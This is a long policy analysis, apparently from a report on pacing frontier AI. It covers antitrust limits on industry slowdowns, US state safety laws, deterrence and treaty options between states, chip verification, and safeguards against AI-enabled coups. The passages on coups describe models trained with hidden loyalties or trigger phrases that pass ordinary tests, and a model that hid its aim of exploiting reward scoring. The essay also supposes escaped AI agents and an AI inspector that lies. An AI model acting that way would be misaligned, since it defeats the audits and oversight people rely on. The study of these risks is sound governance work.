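Even AI companies that wanted to agree on a slower pace of development would risk breaking US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. Customers who wanted better models would see an agreement to delay them as much the same thing.

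Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors cannot justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The Justice Department has also brought a case over an alleged agreement to slow technology. In 1969 it accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled by agreeing not to do so.

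On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

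Public statements alone seem a weak basis for the case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because companies often act alike without one. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for legislation. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because lawyers who see executives sued for praising each other's essays are unlikely to encourage them to meet and agree on a date for the next training run.

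The legal risk varies with the form of cooperation. A company that delays its own training without consulting anyone needs no antitrust waiver. Sharing information about security flaws or developing common tests is usually fairly safe, as long as the companies do not also discuss prices or release plans. A joint limit on the pace of development carries the most risk. The government would review a merger of two leading developers and could sue to block it if it might substantially lessen competition.

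A waiver from the government might not be enough either. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. Only Congress could give firm protection from these suits. It would have to draft an exemption carefully, because companies could use a broad one to divide up markets in the name of safety. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

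Congress could avoid most of the problem by imposing the limit itself. Companies that obey a federal law have not conspired with each other, and a law also binds developers that would have refused to sign an agreement.

### What the laws require

The American laws specific to frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. It also covers some of what happens before release, because developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

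New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, and that they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to a million dollars, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

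None of the three sets a ceiling on capability or a minimum time between models. They make developers explain how they manage risk and report when something goes wrong, which helps outsiders notice danger but leaves the companies free to race. California's law does let the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company that wrote a waiting period into its framework could therefore no longer ignore it quietly, but it could still change the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

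In November, Amodei proposed going further, with five principles for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, and the law would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a company could no longer dismiss them for findings it disliked. The speed limit is the main addition to what the states already require. It would need much larger penalties than New York's, because a fine of a million dollars would not deter a company that expected to gain a lead worth billions.

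Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so such a law may take a long time to pass. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from adopting stricter ones. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and adds that liability alone cannot give companies the right incentives. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost far more. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and no court could collect damages from an AI or a company that had already gained a decisive strategic advantage.

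## Agreements between states and how they could be checked

A federal limit on the pace of AI development would slow every developer in the United States but none in China. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

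Governments can also undo a company's restraint by buying its models for their armed forces, pressing it to keep building, or taking it over. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Patell and Guest 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). Even a company that keeps its distance from its government may look like part of the state to foreigners. After DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any person at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A developer's promise to hold back will therefore mean little to a foreign government unless the developer's own government backs it.

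### Four courses for a government

A government that expects superintelligence can try to build it first, threaten to sabotage anyone who tries, agree with its rivals not to build it, or spend money to keep all of these choices available.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for building superintelligence first in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects it to give its owner a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and wants the United States and its allies to have it before China does. At best, this would give democracies a long enough lead to use part of it for safety work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would aim to determine who gains a decisive strategic advantage, rather than prevent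 anyone from gaining one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object that China would not wait for the project to succeed and would have good reason to attack it first. Satellites could easily detect the project's data centres, and a large share of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to make use of that reaction. In the arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power expects the others to wreck any project that might give it a monopoly of power, so none of them starts one. The attacks could become more severe in steps:

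1. Spies break into the phones and workplace messages of a rival's AI researchers.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders quietly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This form of deterrence needs no treaty and very little trust, and it takes advantage of how hard data centres are to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the whole project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep a clash from spreading, they advise states to build data centres far from cities, explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and let inspectors distinguish a dangerous training run from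 an ordinary chatbot service.

The main difficulty with sabotage is that the attacker has to recognise the dangerous project in time, and everyone has to understand afterwards what happened. Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for a saboteur. But a government might blame a rival for a failure caused by a software bug, and retaliate. Sabotage also leaves the researchers and their methods in place, so it only delays the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects enforcing limits through threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead.

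The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect a misaligned superintelligence to cause human extinction, favours an international halt. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and monitor those between 10²² and that limit. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to a registered site. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach the banned level, so a group too small to register could do little harm by itself.

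If the halt held, nobody would gain a decisive advantage, and people could go on using existing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this implausible because armed forces want the abilities that a halt would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit over time. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a permitted run after five years would achieve as much as one 32 times as large does today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research as well, but a small group of researchers is much harder to find than a data centre, and existing AI models could do part of the forbidden research for them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

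RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, recommends preparing for several of these possibilities in a strategy called Freedom of Action, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. RAND lists five unknowns, including how close the danger is, whether rivals can restrain themselves, and whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage at all. If danger is close, the best strategies are those that gain time. If states can't agree on restraint, only coercion could limit development, and if no decisive advantage is possible, a unilateral bid for one makes little sense. Until these unknowns are better understood, RAND recommends that the United States fund better knowledge of foreign and domestic AI, technology for checking agreements, and emergency plans. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026),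 a separate RAND paper, likewise puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

Much of this spending would be worthwhile whichever course a government later chose. Barnett and Scher of MIRI also want states to build an "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to stop AI development, before they have agreed to use it. But preparation alone doesn't restrain anyone, and waiting can rule out some options. If verification technology takes three years to build and superintelligence takes two, a government that is still undecided will have chosen the race by default. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is already close to pure acceleration, with almost nothing spent on ways to slow development.

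### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the reasons for a national project should oppose it. They do not try to show that those reasons are true. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, military capability would have to leap ahead very suddenly, and the new system would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up.
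2. States understand this and care above all about their own survival.
3. A rival that sees the project nearing success therefore has reason to attack while it still can.
4. If the project succeeds, its builders may lose control of a system that can defeat every army in the world. The sudden leap in step 1 leaves them little time to learn how to control it, and racing leaves them less.
5. If they do keep control, the few people in command could overpower their own government.
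6. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, as long as it could trust the others not to.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to escape the attack in step 3. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but its buildings, power use and purchases would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. The project also gains no lasting lead if spies can steal the model, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to use force. In one war game about such a race, the states that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict.

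Anyone who expects a gradual takeoff will probably reject the first premise. Rejecting it removes the trap, but also most of the case for a crash programme. The ordinary race for economic and military advantage would remain, and the argument does not cover it.

The second premise is vulnerable because states may not all notice the danger at once. A government might race against a rival that is still unaware, expecting it to notice the danger in two years and hoping to finish by then. Katzke and Futerman's reply that there is no reason to race against an unaware rival overlooks this case. A rival might also understand the danger and still not attack, for fear of nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war would be.

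The last step depends on how governments value victory. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) If *p* is the probability that the other side will hold back, then

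- holding back is worth 10*p*, and
- racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*.

Holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so inspectors would need to provide only modest reassurance. But if a government valued winning alone at 9 instead of 2, holding back would be better only if *p* were above 50 percent. If it valued winning alone at 12, it would race whatever it expected the other side to do, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. According to a RAND newsletter, the contest between the United States and China could take this form. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment.

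Governments therefore have to believe that winning would be dangerous before an agreement becomes attractive. Even then, they may build superintelligence for fear that the other side will. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

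### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A state with a large lead may not want to dominate anyone, but its rivals can't directly observe its intentions. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power to do so. They see two special difficulties. A country's good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could punish it, and its leaders may change, or change their minds, before then.

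In their model, imperfect reassurance could still prevent a war. Roughly, a rival attacks if it expects more harm from waiting than from fighting now. Suppose defeat would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, so that it attacks whenever it sees more than a 10 percent chance of defeat. It sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The total risk of defeat is 12.5 percent, so the rival attacks. If the United States can lower only the last probability, to 20 percent, the total risk falls to 5 percent and the rival waits.

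A country's public promise is convincing only if breaking it would hurt the country more than dominating the world would benefit it, and a country that dominated the world might hardly care about its reputation. Spending money to show goodwill is even less convincing, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount to avoid being attacked while it prepared.

Patell and Guest see more promise in assets that a country would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could continue indefinitely because the United States could still use the chips, whereas it could not use money it had deposited. But a superintelligence might help the United States replace the chips quickly or recapture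 them as part of the attack.

In principle, the surest method is to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI that lacks the abilities needed for it or refuses to use them. Developers could start by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But users often get models to break such rules, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it. A model that obeyed the rules might still invent something its owner could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the rules.

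Weapons might be easier to restrict than minds. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that work only in defence. Such a missile might have to determine whether an enemy had attacked first, and either side could try to trick it. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace only has to detect its own location. Even so, a rival would have to verify that the lock was real and that the missiles' owner had no large stock of unlocked ones.

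For the next few years, legal restraints look most credible because foreign governments can see them without examining any AI. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must report military action within 48 hours and generally end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. An AI-assisted first strike might be over before the report was due. Congress could require consultation beforehand, close the exceptions that let presidents delay reports of covert action, and require fuller oversight of secret weapons programmes. A government could still break these laws, but it would need many more people to cooperate. Patell and Guest think that several such measures together might reassure an uncertain rival, but not one that is sure it faces a hostile country with a decisive advantage.

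### Checking what others are building

An agreement to limit AI requires each side to check that the other side's known systems obey the limit and that the other side has no hidden ones. Research by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare found that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often also exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who cite this research, expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence because training it would require huge data centres that states could keep separate from military and everyday AI. That separation may be hard to maintain, since companies use similar chips to train models, serve customers and run research agents.

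| Task | What inspectors could do now | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Follow sales records from the factory and check samples by serial number | Location checks that an owner cannot fake |
| Inspect data centres | Compare the declared equipment, wiring and power use with what is on site | Inspections that reveal no commercial or military secrets |
| Check what is being trained | Read logs and question staff, if the developer cooperates | Proof of what a chip has computed that does not rely on the developer's honesty |
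| Detect hidden sites | Find large sites from satellite images, electricity use and purchases | Reliable ways to find small or scattered sites |

Counting AI chips could start at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced ones, and they depend on lithography machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. A register could record each new chip's serial number, buyer and eventual destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose adding location features to chips through firmware, their built-in software. One method times a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This works only if the owner can't copy the chip's secret identifying key to another machine.

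The register would be missing many chips from the start, because companies have already sold millions without registering them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, and only its government could give inspectors reliable production figures.

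Once the chips are in a data centre, inspectors can check a sample. If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing and inspectors look for 300 chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. They can also compare the electricity bill with the number of chips and look for cables to an undeclared building. These checks require no new science, but inspectors would need a legal right of entry, which neither the United States nor China has offered.

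Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Training a large model in the usual way requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. But in reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task. Scattered groups of chips could do much of this work, and from outside it can look much like serving customers.

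Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would later hand over a record of the training. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches on computers they trusted to see whether the results matched. States would need chips that record snapshots reliably and a secure place to repeat the calculations. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one ambitious family of hardware controls, in which the chip itself could enforce limits, may take several years to develop.

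Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI as the inspector. It would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the developer was complying, so no foreign official would see any secrets. They call the idea speculative. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and an AI able to understand a frontier training run might have its own reasons to lie about it.

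Large hidden sites are easy to find. With cooling, 100,000 advanced chips use around 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A thousand chips use 1.4 megawatts and would fit into an ordinary industrial building. To find a site of that size, a state would probably need an informer, a spy or a discrepancy in the chip register. If the world had 20 million AI chips and the register missed 1 percent of them, 200,000 would be unaccounted for.

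How much this matters depends on the speed of AI progress. If inspectors take three months to discover a violation, the violator gains a three-month lead, which is a factor of about 1.4 in capability if capability doubles every six months and a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. An agreement that slows progress early is therefore also easier to check than one introduced during a fast takeoff.

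### A joint international project

States could also end the race by building advanced AI together. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and compare it with the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons. Clark summarises RAND's version, in which the United States would lead a consortium that included China, with pooled computing power and shared governance. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only a multinational consortium be allowed to develop advanced AI.

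Like a merger of the leading companies, a joint project between states would have no rival able to overtake it, but nobody could resist it if it went wrong. A further advantage is that its members would have less reason to attack it.

To reduce the danger, each member could have a veto over increases in the system's capability and the right to shut it down. But a government could use that right for blackmail, by threatening a shutdown that would harm everyone who relied on the system.

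Physical control is an even harder problem. If every member keeps a copy of the model, any of them can leave and restart the race from a much more advanced position. If there is only one copy, the country that hosts it might seize it. The members could encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the host's soldiers could get to the chips. Placing the project in a small neutral country would reduce the risk of seizure by the host, but not by a powerful member with an army nearby.

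A joint project would also need verification, because each member would have to make sure that the others were not using what they had learned from it to run secret projects at home. States that could not agree on inspections therefore probably could not run a joint project successfully.

### The United States and China in late 2026

Contacts between the US and Chinese governments have so far dealt with accidents and misunderstandings, not limits on capability. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 20 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Later that week the two leaders agreed to set up an AI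 safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

A hotline could be very useful in a crisis. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese power stations, a quick call might persuade China that the American state was not attacking it, and might help the two sides shut the agents down. But on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert. A company or government might also hesitate to report an incident that exposed a weakness in its systems.

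In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgement, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help define a limit that both countries accept. But when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

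The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than the agreement of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves an AI's recommendation in five seconds would meet it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but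 BigGo Finance is a minor outlet and "minimum guardrails" doesn't commit either country to a particular limit.

Chinese reactions to pacing have been mostly hostile. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed his warning as fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). Experts whom Qi quotes in the state-run Global Times saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China.

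Despite that reaction, China might still accept a limit that applied equally to everyone. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). But some influential Chinese experts object to slowing down at all. On December 2 Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). He wanted regulation to focus on making AI trustworthy. Advisers do not set policy, but his remarks suggest that China does not yet share the fear of winning that Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on.

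Export controls make an agreement both easier and harder to reach. They help American companies keep the lead that would let them slow down safely, and they give Washington something to offer in return for inspections. But they also encourage China to build its own chips, which are harder for foreigners to count. And they encourage it to see any American proposal as a way of keeping it behind. The United States tightened its restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the main strains on relations. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats the place of export controls in the dialogue as unsettled, along with open-source models and who should attend. At an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign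 policy officials.

A wider agreement looks further off. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four days earlier, Trump had told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A framework without the United States could not limit most of the leading developers, but it could train inspectors and test methods before any treaty required them. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that gave its inspectors their main task.

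## Limits on the people who run the project

An obedient AI could give a decisive strategic advantage to whoever commands it, and tests for misalignment would not detect this risk. The danger depends on what the commander wants and how many other people have to cooperate.

### Why people might not use the advantage

*Superintelligence* gives several reasons why a human organisation with a decisive advantage might never use it to create a singleton. People dislike large risks, and each extra billion dollars matters less to them than the last, so most would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

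Suppose a leader with a billion dollars considers trying to seize power, which would multiply this fortune by a thousand if it succeeded and divide it by a thousand if it failed. A leader who cared only about the average outcome would try at any chance of success above about 0.1 percent. One who valued every tenfold gain equally would want a chance above 50 percent. The second leader is much safer, but would also try if a superintelligent adviser raised the chance of success to 90 percent. Diminishing returns from wealth also do little to restrain someone who cares more about safety from prosecution or the permanent triumph of a religion.

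Bostrom also mentions the harm a takeover would cause. If the United States had attempted one during its nuclear monopoly, the harm would have included a war that killed millions. An AI that could disable an army's communications without killing anyone would make the decision to attempt a takeover easier.

Conspirators also have to fear each other. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 could take power from the other 40, but 35 of the 60 could then take it from the remaining 25. Everyone has some reason to keep the existing rules, since nobody can be sure of being in the faction that ends up with power.

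This restraint weakens most when AI replaces human staff. If an illegal plan needs 500 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is below 1 percent. If the plan needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

Moral limits restrain subordinates as well as leaders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with an army of obedient machines would not depend on subordinates who might refuse, so his own conscience would be the only moral limit on him.

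Staff can protect a leader too. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. If AI had been doing most of the company's work, the threat of mass resignations would have mattered much less, and the outcome might have depended on whose instructions the AI followed during the dispute.

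### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so its argument relies on how past coups worked and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

A leader could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only that leader. One safeguard is to require several people to approve dangerous uses of the AI. For example, any use for military planning could require three of five digital keys, held by the company, its auditors and different branches of government. A chief executive with one key would then have to persuade two other keyholders. This works only if the computers will not run the request without the required keys and the chief executive cannot choose the other keyholders. Even then, a patient leader might divide a plan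 into requests that each look harmless.

The developer could also train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power. When one soldier refuses an order, the commander can ask another, but if one copy of a model refuses, the other copies probably will too. Deciding when a model should refuse is hard if both sides claim to be acting lawfully, such as when a president sends troops to the capital after a disputed election. Anyone who controls the model's weights can train the refusal away, so the approval rule has to cover retraining.

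The second route is a hidden loyalty. An engineer, an executive or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving one person. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. That person might secretly control all of those successors by the time governments and armies depended on them.

Outside auditors could look for such loyalties before anyone deploys the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers and to hide this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

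This is good evidence that auditors need deep access, but weaker evidence that they would find a real hidden loyalty, because a saboteur in charge of the project could falsify the training records. A model that showed its loyalty only after reading a particular twelve-character phrase could also pass almost any number of ordinary tests. Auditors would therefore need to keep their own copies of the training data from the start and examine the older models that helped with training.

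A coup could also succeed because only a few people had access to a very capable AI, even if it had no special loyalty to them. The head of a company might use an unreleased model to find weaknesses in the army's networks while everyone else still had last year's model. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to share strong capabilities with several parts of government. If a president's office had a system that could plan military operations, the legislature and the courts would need systems good enough to recognise those plans. But each additional user gives thieves another target.

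Records of how leaders use the AI would help against all three routes, provided the leaders could not erase them. A company can include in each log entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. If it sends the newest fingerprint to a regulator every day, the regulator can tell when someone has rewritten last month's entries. The leaders could still try to run the AI without recording it, but inspectors can check for that by comparing the log with the hours the company's chips ran. Inspectors would also need to read the log often, because a coup that takes a week could succeed between quarterly inspections.

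### Promises made in advance

A project can promise to limit itself before it knows whether it will win. The promise requires little sacrifice at that stage, because most projects expect someone else to finish first or are unsure that anyone will gain a decisive advantage.

At the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. The leading companies accept something like it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes commitments to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But a leader who sincerely believed that humanity would benefit from his rule could make the same commitment.

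O'Keefe's *The Windfall Clause* describes a way to turn part of the principle into a contract. A company would commit now to give away a share of its profits if they ever reached a substantial fraction of world output, and would owe nothing otherwise. Suppose the clause took 20 percent of profits above 1 percent of world output, and world output were 120 trillion dollars. A company that made 5 trillion dollars in profit would give away 20 percent of the 3.8 trillion above the 1.2 trillion threshold, or 760 billion dollars.

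O'Keefe argues that American corporate law permits directors to make this promise, but it is harder to make a company keep it. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that the damages an English court would award might not adequately compensate the other party, and that often no better remedy would be available, which could make the agreement "practically unenforceable". A companion post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, examines when a company would profit from deliberately breaking the contract and paying whatever the court ordered. It also considers whether courts would more readily enforce a clause that promised shares instead of cash.

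Handing over the shares beforehand avoids some of these difficulties. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on November 20. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake.

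A foundation can hold valuable shares long before it uses them to benefit anyone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI made about 41 million dollars in grants in 2025, or roughly 0.025 percent of what its interests in the company were worth at the end of that year. The company restructured only that October, so one year's grants are weak evidence of what the foundation will eventually do. More importantly, a company could pay out every dollar it had promised and still decide alone what its superintelligence did. The shares in Anthropic's fund, for example, carry no general voting rights.

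### Who could stop Anthropic or OpenAI

Anthropic, which began selling shares to the public in November, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, that was about 22,500 shares at the November 20 price. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

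*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how two groups choose Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four. The seven founders elect the other three through a jointly owned special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Ordinary investors cannot outvote either group, so they cannot overturn a cautious decision to get faster profits, but they also cannot restrain reckless founders.

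No single founder controls the special share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the votes of the public shareholders, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power does not expire. The trustees could replace their four directors, and the new majority could dismiss the chief executive.

The trust has several weaknesses, though. Trustees choose their own successors, after giving notice to a board committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a founder and the chief executive's sister, is due to sit on that committee. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the registration statement, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told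 Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that decisions about releasing a dangerous model must go to the board.

A vacancy can also deprive the trust of its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. The trust's directors then had only three of six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

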